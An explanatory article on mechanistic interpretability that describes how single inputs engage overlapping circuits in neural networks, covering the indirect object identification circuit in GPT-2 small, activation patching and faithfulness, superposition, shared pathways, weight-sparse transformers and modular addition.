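# How one input takes part in several overlapping circuits across a neural network's layers

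## What it means for an input to use several circuits

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer has many small units, and training, rather than a programmer, determines what each unit computes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those computations are. On the simple tasks they have studied most, an answer tends to depend on a small part of the network, called a circuit. But circuits are seldom separate from one another. One input can activate several at once, two circuits can share a unit, and two nearly identical sentences can rely on different circuits.

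### A transformer as a graph

Most of the evidence comes from transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats this vector as a running sum and calls it the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, the vector the model has learned for that token and its position. Each layer computes a new vector from the current sum and adds it to the sum. After the last layer, a matrix converts the sum into logits, one score for each possible next token, with higher scores for more probable tokens.

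The layers contain two kinds of component, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An attention head moves information between tokens by putting weights on earlier tokens ("attending" to them) and copying over a transformed version of their vectors' contents. An MLP block processes each token's vector separately through a wide row of neurons. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds a contribution to the stream, so an analyst can treat them as separate parts.

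Since the stream is a sum, the input to a head in layer 9 includes the output of every component in layers 0 to 8. Each component therefore connects directly to every later one, which makes the transformer a directed graph whose nodes are components and whose edges run from one component's output to another's input. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is still the field's standard model to study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. That makes only 156 components, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The number is so large partly because each head has three separate inputs (query, key and value), and an edge can end at any of them.

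The nodes can be whole heads and MLP blocks, but they can also be single neurons, pieces of a weight matrix, or features, which are directions in activation space that each stand for one property of the input. "Unit" is the neutral word for any of these. The choice of unit changes the scale of the problem. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares five models that have between 234 and 1,188 components each, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. At any of these scales, a circuit is a subgraph (a set of units and the edges between them) that accounts for a given behaviour.

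### The Mary and John sentence

The right continuation of the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification (IOI) and traced a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. Their main measure is the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 such prompts, the logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

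IOI prompts come in two orders. Write A for the name that is the answer and B for the name that occurs twice, then read off the names as they appear, with the answer last. The prompt above gives Mary, John, John, Mary, which is ABBA. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" gives John, Mary, John, Mary, which is BABA. The words and the answer are the same; only the first two names have changed places. (Some papers leave off the final letter, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) does, and write ABB and BAB.)

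The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains 26 attention heads. On the ABBA prompt it works roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend back to the first "John" and write its position into the stream.
2. At the final "to", S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pick up that position and write it where it lowers the next group's attention to "John".
3. Name Mover Heads, also at "to", therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

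Induction Heads also perform the first step, but by a different mechanism. They attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John", and so arrive at the same position. Both groups of heads feed the same S-Inhibition Heads, so in a single pass this short sentence sets off two computations that merge a few layers later.

### From interventions to circuits

To test whether a head matters, researchers change its activity and observe the effect on the output. A crude method is ablation, which replaces the head's activity with zero or with an average. Wang and colleagues found that using zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later units rely on the average value as a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information about which name repeats.

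Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure, which could be applied to the ABBA prompt. An experimenter would first run a corrupted prompt, "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John", and save all the activations. They would then run the original (clean) prompt, but overwrite one head's output with the saved value. If the logit difference falls, that head carried information about who was giving the drink. The experiment can detect only heads whose output differs between the two prompts. Both prompts are in English and call for a name, so a head that deals only with those facts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

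Patching every edge separately takes a run per edge. Most studies therefore rely on an attribution score, a cheap estimate (usually from gradients) of how much one unit or edge contributes to the output on a given input. These scores lead to two different objects:

- A per-input circuit is the circuit for one prompt alone. Li and Subramani take the highest-scoring units, say the top 10%, on that prompt.
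- A task circuit is a single circuit for a whole dataset. Li and Subramani keep the units that recur in at least a set share of the per-input circuits. The more common recipe, as Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe it, averages the scores over all prompts first and then keeps the top-ranked edges.

Averaging scores across prompts and applying a 50% recurrence rule can select different heads. A head that is essential on a tenth of the prompts and unused on the rest fails the recurrence rule, but averaging may keep it if its score on that tenth is large.

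Neither recipe guarantees that the result works. The usual check is faithfulness: run the clean prompt, let every edge outside the circuit carry its value from the corrupted run, and see how much of the behaviour is left. As a formula,

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full model, and ∅ the empty circuit, with everything corrupted. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the corrupted baseline.

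A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing how the prompt was corrupted. Suppose the full model favours "Mary" by 3.5 logits and the circuit alone favours her by 2.1. Suppose also that with the corrupted prompt above, in which Mary is the giver, the empty circuit favours "John" by 3.5. Faithfulness is then (2.1 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.8. Hanna and colleagues instead corrupt IOI prompts by changing the second "John" to a third name, which leaves the two candidates about equally likely and puts the baseline near 0. A circuit that still reached 2.1 under that corruption would score about 0.6.

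The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. GPT-2 small contains heads that make the right name less likely, so a circuit that leaves them out can outperform the full model. Whether that is good depends on the aim. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (*MIB*, 2025) point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" both to find the parts of a model that help with a task and to find the parts that reproduce its behavior, including its mistakes. For the second purpose, a score of 1.2 is as large an error as 0.8.

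### What "used" can mean

Does the model use its Name Mover Heads on the Mary and John sentence? It depends on the test.

These heads are certainly active. Wang and colleagues measured an average attention of 0.59 from the heads to the correct name, and the heads write that name towards the output. Researchers can observe this activity without changing the model, but the activity alone doesn't establish that the output depends on it.

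The three Name Mover Heads are hardly necessary by the simplest test. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying, and the heads that normally push against the correct name did so less.

The Name Mover Heads are also not *sufficient* on their own, because their preference for "Mary" over "John" comes from the S-Inhibition Heads. The whole circuit of 26 heads is much closer to sufficient, since it kept 87% of the model's logit difference with everything else knocked out.

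Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain why tests of necessity and sufficiency can disagree. Suppose unit C fires only if A *and* B both fire. Corrupting any one of the three in a clean run (noising) breaks the output, so noising finds all three units. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run (denoising) does nothing, because B is still corrupted, so denoising finds only C. Now suppose C fires if A *or* B fires. Corrupting A alone has no effect, because B still makes C fire, while restoring either A or B is enough to recover the output. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness* (2025) attributes the gaps in published circuits to such OR gates and proposes combining the two tests.

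Multiple circuits are hard to detect in the OR case, where any one of them can produce the answer. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough, so neither is necessary. A researcher who removes one circuit at a time will conclude that the input uses neither. One who stops searching after finding a faithful circuit will miss the other.

Denoising can also make a unit look sufficient when it isn't, because a late unit's activation copied from a clean run carries the results of earlier clean computation. In Heimersheim and Nanda's toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one early head and one later neuron. Restoring the neuron alone brings the answer back, even though the neuron can't produce it without the head. Running a circuit with everything else corrupted is a stricter test.

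### Three things called overlap

"Overlap" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that one input uses several circuits in the same pass, that two inputs use the same units, or that the circuits for two tasks share units. A very small network is enough to show that these are separate facts.

The example network has three layers with two units in each, one on the left and one on the right. L1 feeds L2, which feeds L3. R1 feeds R2, which feeds R3. No edges connect the two sides, and L3 and R3 both add to the output. The network has two circuits, the left chain and the right chain. It processes four inputs, w and x from task A and y and z from task B. The table gives an invented attribution score for every unit on every input.

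| Layer | Unit | w (task A) | x (task A) | y (task B) | z (task B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | R1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | L2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | R2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | L3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | R3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Each column is a participation profile, a layer-by-layer record of which units and circuits one input uses and how strongly. The term is not standard, but there are closely related ideas. Rai and colleagues, for instance, represent each prompt by the attribution scores of all its edges.

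Input x runs both chains in one pass, although the chains share no units. Inputs y and z use the same units, but each runs only one circuit. If a task's circuit consists of every unit that at least half of its inputs use, task A's circuit contains all six units and task B's contains the right chain, so the two circuits share three units. But w, an input from task A, shares no units with y or z. If x were replaced with an input that runs only the right chain, both task circuits would stay the same, even though no input would then use two circuits at once.

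The usual measure of such sharing is the Jaccard index, the size of the intersection of two sets divided by the size of their union. It is 3/3 = 1 for y and z, 0/6 = 0 for w and y, and 3/6 = 0.5 for x and y. The last value doesn't show that x uses everything y uses, and it is below 1 only because x also uses three others.

Measurements of overlap in real models also need to specify what was compared. Li and Subramani found that the units recurring in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up 88.6% of a typical per-input circuit when the units were whole components, and 3.9% when they were neurons. Between the component circuits of two different tasks, the average Jaccard index was 0.56, so many of the components shared by one task's prompts are also used in other tasks.

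Two prompts can also use the same unit in different computations. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced one circuit per IOI prompt in GPT-2 small. Head 9 of layer 9, one of the Name Mover Heads, takes part in the circuits for both ABBA and BABA prompts, but it receives different signals from earlier heads. In a BABA prompt the answer is the second of the two names, and several earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". In an ABBA prompt the answer comes first, so that mark cannot pick it out, and the head receives more general cues about sentence structure instead. A profile with heads as its rows would have an entry for this head under both prompts but would not show this difference. When Franco and colleagues compared the signals along each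 edge, the GPT-2 small prompts split cleanly into an ABBA group and a BABA group.

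## Why circuits share parts of the network

In the invented three-layer network, the left and right chains share no units because no edges connect them. Circuits in trained networks are rarely so separate, for several possible reasons. The network may have fewer neurons than its circuits would need if each had its own. Training may favour units that serve many inputs. Different inputs may require some of the same steps. Ordinary training also does little to keep unneeded connections at zero. All four could be true of one model, but they lead to different expectations about which circuits overlap and what the shared units do.

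### More features than neurons

A layer with 1,000 neurons can have at most 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these directions to represent more features than it has neurons or dimensions. Each neuron then contributes to many features, and reading one feature also picks up a little of every other feature present. This error stays small as long as only a few features are present at once.

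Storing features in this way is easier than computing with them. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) studied how many neurons a layer needs to compute, for every pair of m yes-or-no features, whether both are present. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise.

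A design that needs fewer neurons connects each neuron to a random subset of the features. Suppose one neuron is connected to features 3, 17, 42 and 88, and outputs 1 whenever exactly two of them are present. It helps detect six different pairs, but its output is the same for 3 and 17 as for 42 and 88. Averaging over all the neurons connected to both 3 and 17 distinguishes the two cases, because hardly any of those neurons are also connected to both 42 and 88. For a fixed error and a fixed number of features present at once, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of m, the total number of features. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the layer needs roughly √m neurons.

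In a deeper network, small errors in one layer carry into the next and can grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues therefore follow each computing layer with an error-correction layer. This works because a yes-or-no feature should be either 0 or 1, so a layer can push a 0.1 back towards 0. With these extra layers, a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, ignoring logarithmic factors, on nearly all sufficiently sparse inputs. The network needs twice as many layers as the logical circuit.

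Hänni and colleagues also proved that an observer can read off all the pairs from a wide enough layer with random, untrained weights. A unit can therefore carry information about a feature without belonging to any circuit that uses it, so two inputs that activate the same readable feature don't necessarily share a computation.

### Many small circuits in one network

A later construction replaces the logic gates with small networks. It starts with T small circuits, each an MLP with L layers of d neurons, and places them in one large MLP with L layers of D neurons. D is greater than d but less than Td, so the circuits have to share neurons. On any input, at most z of the circuits are active, with z much smaller than T, and all the neurons of an inactive circuit should be at zero.

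The placement in each layer works as follows:

1. Divide the D neurons into d groups of equal size. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on. Neurons of the same circuit are often active together, so this keeps them off each other's territory.
2. Within its group, copy each circuit neuron onto S large neurons, chosen so that any two circuits have at most one large neuron in common there.
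3. To read a circuit neuron's value, average its S copies. If another active circuit occupies one of them, its signal enters the average at only 1/S of its strength.
4. Reshuffle the placements in the next layer, so that the same circuits don't keep meeting.

The large weight matrix is the sum of all the small ones, each spread over its own circuit's neurons.

Interference begins when an active circuit, A, shares neurons with an inactive one, B. Part of A's signal then appears in B, whose signal should be zero. This false signal is typically about √(zd/D) in size. B's weights are still in the matrix while B is inactive, so they multiply the false signal and pass the result to B's neurons in the next layer. Some of those neurons also belong to active circuits, so they are open and let the noise through. Each inactive circuit adds very little noise, but the noise from nearly T of them adds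 up.

In an idle circuit, the ReLUs turn small false signals back into zero, so the noise there never accumulates. An active circuit has no such protection, since a neuron that lets the signal through also lets the noise through. From the second layer on, the noise in active circuits at layer l is about

√((l − 1) · z · T · d² / D²).

For the average circuit to work, T must stay well below D²/(zd²). For every circuit to work on every permitted input, the limit is about D²/(z²d²), again ignoring logarithmic factors. A small circuit has d² weights per layer and the large network has D², so the circuits together can't have more weights than the large network. Both limits on T are far below the number of features the same layer could merely store, which grows exponentially with D.

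The first version of this construction reached a similar conclusion about weights, but its error calculation for networks with several layers was wrong. It placed the circuits in random overlapping subspaces of a residual stream, where the noise would have grown too much from layer to layer. The repaired version drops the residual stream, limits how many neurons two circuits can share, and relies on closed ReLUs to stop noise passing between idle circuits. Without any suppression, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is above 1 whenever the circuits have more neurons in total than the network.

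### What happened when researchers built one

To test the theory, researchers set the weights of such a network by hand, with D = 1,000, d = 4, S = 6 and T = 557. Each circuit had to rotate its own two-number vector by a fixed angle in every layer, but only when its on-off value was 1. Two of its four neurons carried the vector, and the other two kept the on-off value close to 0 or 1. The theory assumed that different circuits' weights were uncorrelated, but the weights for these rotations were correlated. The researchers therefore had to embed the average of all the circuits' weights separately from each circuit's deviation from it.

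The 557 circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer between them, more than twice the 1,000 available. Each of the four groups contains 250 large neurons and has to hold 557 × 6 = 3,342 copies, so an average neuron serves about 13 circuits. Each circuit uses 24 of the 1,000 neurons. It shares one neuron in each group with roughly 74 of the other 556 circuits, and none with the rest. Two circuits that overlap therefore share 4 of their 44 distinct neurons, a Jaccard index of 0.09.

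For a vector of length 1, the builders' error formula for these circuits predicts a mean squared error of 0 in the first layer, 0.008 in the second and 0.015 in the third when one circuit is active. When two are active, it predicts 0.03, 0.14 and 0.25. An error of 1 is no better than guessing the average vector.

The measured errors matched the theory while they were small, then grew faster than predicted. Once the noise was large enough to switch on neurons that should have been off, those neurons let in more noise, which switched on others. When one circuit was active at a time, all 557 circuits beat guessing for the first two rotations. With two active, all of them beat guessing only for the first rotation, and with three active, at least one circuit failed to beat guessing even for the first. The average circuit beat guessing for the first three of the five rotations.

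The formula D²/d² gives 62,500 for a network of this size, but it leaves out constants and logarithms that matter a great deal. In the tests, the theory held as long as Td²/D² was below about 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than about 250 circuits, and 250 would fit even if each had four neurons to itself. The benefit of sharing neurons should increase with width. If the same threshold held at D = 10,000, the network would have room for 25,000 circuits, against 2,500 with separate neurons.

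If lack of space were the main cause of overlap, each circuit would use a small fraction of the neurons, and two circuits would share only a few. The shared neurons would differ from layer to layer and would do unrelated work for each circuit. The construction assigns neurons without regard to what the circuits do. Training could do better by giving the same neurons to circuits that are seldom active together, since they would seldom disturb each other. Early experiments give some support to the prediction that each circuit uses a small fraction of the neurons. Toy networks trained with a single computing layer confined each circuit to a few neurons only when noise was added to their inputs to mimic what a later layer would receive.

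This pattern would not show up if we counted whole MLP blocks. All 557 rotation circuits run through the same blocks, so their Jaccard index at the block level is 1, even for pairs that share no neurons. The average of 0.56 that Li and Subramani found between the component circuits of different tasks is therefore compatible with almost any explanation of why circuits share parts.

It's also unclear how much of their capacity real models use. Informal and very early attempts to split the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into independent pieces have seldom produced more pieces than a layer has neurons. If that holds up, capacity is less scarce than the theory allows for, and many skills that look separate may come from a smaller number of general ones. A model that stores "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" doesn't need two independent lookups, because both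 can use the same neurons to arrive at "Paris".

### Pathways that serve many tasks

Training may favour that kind of reuse even when the network has plenty of room. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) analyses this in gated deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, but whose gates open or close particular connections for each input. The gates make the network nonlinear while keeping the mathematics simple enough to solve.

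In such a network, a path is a chain of connections from an input to an output. Training changes the weights W of a connection e according to

τ · dW/dt = Σ over paths p through e of (weights after e on p)ᵀ · E(p) · (weights before e on p)ᵀ

where τ sets the speed of learning and ᵀ marks a transposed matrix. E(p) is the error that remains to be corrected on path p, calculated from the inputs for which the gates open that path. Every path through the connection adds a term to the sum. A connection that lies on many paths therefore changes faster, provided that the terms push in similar directions. Terms that push in opposite directions cancel, so the advantage belongs to tasks that want roughly the same thing from the connection.

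The main example is a routing problem, which can be pictured with ten cameras and ten displays. The network receives a picture from one camera and has to show a description of it on a chosen display. The correct description doesn't depend on which camera or display is used. With M cameras and M displays there are M² routes, so ten of each give 100. The network could give each route its own hidden pathway, let small groups of routes share one, or send all 100 through the same one. Each design can fit the training data perfectly.

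Let P be the number of routes that share a hidden pathway. For weights that start small and balanced, and with all routes in training, Saxe and colleagues reduce the whole learning process to two equations for each independent pattern in the data:

τ · db₁/dt = (√P / M²) · b₁b₂ · (s − b₁²b₂v)

τ · db₂/dt = (P / M²) · b₁² · (s − b₁²b₂v)

Here b₁ is the strength of the pattern in the input and output weights, and b₂ is its strength in the hidden weights. The constant s measures how strongly the pattern links inputs to targets in the data, and v measures how much the inputs vary along the pattern. The bracket is the remaining error, and learning stops when it reaches zero.

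With ten cameras and ten displays, a dedicated pathway has P = 1, which makes both fractions 1/100. If all routes share one pathway, P is 100, and the fractions are 1/10 for the outer weights and 1 for the hidden weights. At equal strengths, the shared hidden weights therefore grow 100 times as fast as the dedicated ones. The race in the paper's title occurs when a network contains both kinds of pathway. The shared one removes most of the error before the dedicated ones have grown much, leaving them little to learn.

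Whether the network learns the shared solution depends on how many combinations of input and output domains the training data covers. In simulations with ten input and ten output domains, the network reliably learned the shared solution only when each input domain appeared with about 40% of the output domains. It could then also handle combinations absent from training. Saxe and colleagues found a similar threshold with handwritten digits and small photographs, after giving each domain its own transformation of the data.

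Networks that started with large weights still learned the trained routes, but each input domain kept its own internal representation, and untrained routes failed. The theory takes the gates as given, so it does not explain how a network comes to open one path and close another. It also treats everything outside the gates as linear. In one small test, on the exclusive-or problem (answer yes if exactly one of two inputs is on), the theory closely tracked an ordinary ReLU network. This gives some reason to expect the same tendency elsewhere, but the equations do not cover how a transformer's attention patterns and MLP activations change during training.

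A neuron shared for this reason does the same job in both circuits. Removing it should damage both tasks in similar ways, and the amount of sharing should depend on how much the tasks have in common. In the camera example, most of the sharing is in the middle of the network, because all 100 routes can meet there while only ten pass through any one input or output matrix. This pattern results from the example's use of separate input and output matrices. A language model, by contrast, uses the same token embeddings and output matrix for every task.

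### Steps that most inputs need

Circuits would probably share some parts however the network was trained, because many inputs need the same processing. A language model's first layer receives only token and position embeddings, and the model has to work out things such as which pieces of a word belong together before it can do much else. At the end, it has to turn the result of its computation into scores for the next token. Two prompts about unrelated subjects can need the same operations in the early and late layers and differ mainly in the middle ones. This may be one reason why MLP blocks appear in nearly every task circuit.

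One such common step, estimating which tokens often follow the latest one, helps with any prompt and is easy to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained the models described below with a separate table that contributes a score for each possible next token based only on the latest token. The table improved the models' predictions and meant the other weights did not have to memorise the same frequencies. In an ordinary transformer, the attention heads and MLP blocks have to do at least part of this work on every prompt.

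Circuits that start separately can also converge. The image model InceptionV1 has separate detectors for dogs facing left and dogs facing right, and both feed a detector for dogs facing either way. Similarly, the Duplicate Token Heads and Induction Heads in the Mary and John circuit both feed the S-Inhibition Heads. A later step is worth sharing if it depends only on the result of the earlier steps and not on how they produced it.

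Activation patching can hide this kind of overlap because it misses units whose output is the same on both prompts. Circuits traced with closely matched prompts may therefore look more separate than the computations are.

### Forcing most weights to zero

The remaining explanation is that nothing keeps circuits apart. In an ordinary dense model, nearly every weight is nonzero, and each neuron reads from and writes to the whole residual stream. A circuit can spread over many neurons without penalty, and each of those neurons connects it to other circuits.

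Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) reports that each neuron in the resulting models connects to only a few dozen others, while a neuron in a dense model connects to thousands.

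To compare circuits in sparse and dense models, the researchers wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still do it with every other node fixed at its average activity over the training data. Each node was a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or a single point at which a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. The circuits in dense models were roughly 16 times as large as those in sparse models with about the same overall prediction loss. Removing a sparse model's circuit while leaving everything else in place severely damaged the model's performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

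The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Two neurons in the first MLP block detect the quotation mark that opens a string and record its type. An attention head in layer 10 then finds that mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The two neurons and the circuit's two main attention channels have 41 edges in total, 32 of which lead to other parts of the network and play no part in this task. Other circuits are less isolated. For example, the main channels of the circuit that counts nested brackets have 283 edges to the rest of the model.

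Smaller circuits don't necessarily overlap less, since two circuits of 12 nodes could in principle consist of the same 12 nodes. Gao and colleagues report that some nodes keep a single meaning across the whole training distribution and others do not. In the more complex circuits, concepts are still often spread over several nodes that also perform other tasks, though much less than in dense models.

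Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable use. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero, collected the positions in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program to identify such positions. They then restored the weight only at the positions the program selected. To count as interpretable, the weight had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance there and no more than 25% everywhere else. The program could select at most half of all positions, and the result had to hold on text that the language model had not seen.

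In one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed. In a second sparse model, trained on simple stories, 9.6% passed, compared with 1.5% in a dense model with the same architecture and training text. In Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained model, 0.4% passed. The fairest comparison is between the second sparse model and its dense counterpart, and it supports the idea that dense training mixes up the uses of individual weights. But most of the sampled weights in the sparse models failed too. A weight can fail without serving several circuits, since its use may be hard to describe or its effect too small to measure.

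Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models, whose circuits are more separate, need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits simpler but predictions worse. The researchers also had trouble keeping circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. OpenAI cautions that the approach may not extend to more capable systems, and that much of what even these small models compute remains unexplained.

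Some of the extra computation has causes other than losing the space that superposition saves. For example, the training method leaves many neurons permanently inactive, and the software gains little from the zero weights. Widening the models while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed gave clearer evidence. Their predictions improved and their circuits shrank, as one would expect if circuits had been sharing neurons partly for lack of room.

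Some evidence also suggests that sparse and dense models count brackets in a similar way, although the dense ones need far more units to do so. The sparse circuit averages over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

### Which circuits should overlap

The explanations differ most clearly in which pairs of circuits they expect to share units, and in what those units do.

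| Reason for sharing | Circuits most likely to overlap | What a shared unit does |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Circuits that are rarely active together, whether or not they are related | Different work for each circuit |
| Faster learning of shared pathways | Circuits for related tasks | The same work for each |
| Common steps | Nearly all circuits, mostly in the first and last layers | General work that doesn't depend on the task |
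| Dense weights | Any circuits, through many weak connections | Often little that either circuit needs |

Inputs that activate two circuits at once can help distinguish the first two explanations. If the circuits share neurons for lack of space, each should become less accurate when the other is also active, as the rotation circuits did. If they share a step that does the same work for both, there is no reason to expect that interference. Another test is to remove a shared neuron. In the hand-built network, a neuron holds one of six copies for each of about 13 circuits, so removing it would slightly damage many unrelated tasks. Removing a neuron that performs a common step for two related tasks should hurt both in the same way.

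For some real pairs of circuits, both explanations predict the same overlap. An IOI prompt is either ABBA or BABA, so the circuits for the two orders never have to run on the same prompt and could share neurons without interference. They are also closely related, which makes a shared pathway quick to learn. Since both explanations predict overlap, finding head 9 of layer 9 in both circuits doesn't favour either one. It would be more useful to compare the signals that the head receives, which differ between the two circuits.

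## Prompts answered by several mechanisms at once

The ABBA and BABA circuits never have to run on the same prompt, but other circuits do. Researchers have found prompts on which several computations run in parallel and together determine the answer, both in small networks trained on a single task and in commercial language models. But any set of units can be divided in two, so in each case it remains unclear whether the network has several circuits or an analyst has split one.

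### Testing a cut

Suppose an analyst divides a circuit into sets A and B, and removing either one lowers the right answer's logit by 2. Removing both at once helps to show how the sets combine. A total drop of 4 means that A and B make separate contributions that add up. A total drop of only 2 suggests that they are steps in one chain, which fails when either step is missing. If instead removing A or B alone barely lowers the logit but removing both lowers it by 4, each set can replace the other, as in the OR gate.

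The comparison should use logits rather than accuracy. If either contribution alone keeps the right answer ranked first, accuracy won't fall until both are removed, so two separate contributions will look like substitutes.

Two groups of components can have effects that add up without being separate circuits. All the neurons in the last MLP block add their outputs to the residual stream, so an arbitrary split into odd-numbered and even-numbered neurons would nearly pass a test of whether effects add up. The analyst also needs to change the information that A reads and check that B still behaves as before. The odd and even neurons would usually fail this second test, because a change to the block's input affects both halves.

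### Five frequencies in modular addition

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 50 + 80 gives 17. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and adds by rotating. It does this at five frequencies at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency k, adding 1 to a number moves its position by k/113 of a full circle.

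1. The embedding matrix converts the two numbers, a and b, into the sines and cosines of their angles at each frequency.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these into the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. The output matrices give each candidate answer c a score of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at each frequency, and add the five scores with certain weights.

The right answer scores 1 at every frequency. For 50 + 80, with equal weights for simplicity, it compares with two wrong answers as follows:

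| Frequency | 17 (right) | 25 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14, eight steps make 112/113 of a turn, so 25 falls very close to 17. The same thing happens at all the other frequencies, with a different pair of wrong answers next to the right one. Since 113 is prime, the candidates fall on 113 evenly spaced points, and the two points next to the right answer always score 0.998. Other moduli can produce exact ties. Modulo 12, for instance, numbers that are 4 apart fall on the same point at frequency 3.

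With all five frequencies, the strongest wrong answers are 1 and 33, which are both 16 away from 17 and each score 2.59. The right answer's lead grows from about 0.0015 with one frequency to 2.41 with five. A single frequency would still put the right answer first if the network computed it exactly, but the network would have to multiply the scores by about 6,500 to give that answer a lead of 10 logits. With five frequencies, it would have to multiply them by about 4.

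The five computations share one attention layer and one MLP block, and their results combine in the logits. For 433 of the block's 512 neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activity. The 44 neurons in the frequency-14 group affect the logits almost entirely through that frequency's sine and cosine. Nanda and colleagues found that deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

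Nanda and colleagues refer to all this as a single circuit. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, cite the same work as support for the idea that models add up several independent circuits. Deleting frequencies from the logits can't show which description is right, because contributions to the logits add up by definition. A more informative experiment would change the embedding, replacing the frequency-14 part of the embedding for 50 with the one for 60. If the circuits are separate, the frequency-14 score should now peak at 27, the answer to 60 + 80, while the other four still peak at 17.

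The grouping of the neurons suggests that this would largely work. Some crosstalk could remain because 79 neurons don't closely follow a single frequency and the attention weights vary with the inputs.

The groups are also visible only when the inputs are described in a suitable way. Earlier work on modular multiplication found that networks seemed to use every frequency, which made the task look like one dense computation. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analyzing the networks with the wrong kind of frequency. Multiplication becomes addition of exponents if each nonzero number is rewritten as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When frequencies are computed over the exponents, the neurons again fall into clean groups by frequency.

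An analyst can miss a real division by looking at the weights in the wrong terms. The number of parallel computations also depends on the network. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings of three to eight frequencies in one-layer transformers, but about half the modulus in one-layer MLPs, or about 56 frequencies for a modulus of 113.

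### Rules of thumb for ordinary arithmetic

Language models learn arithmetic from general text, and their methods are less tidy. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama3-8B, a 32-layer open model from Meta. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final position. From about layer 16 on, the MLP blocks at that position build up the answer. A circuit of these heads and blocks had a faithfulness of 0.96.

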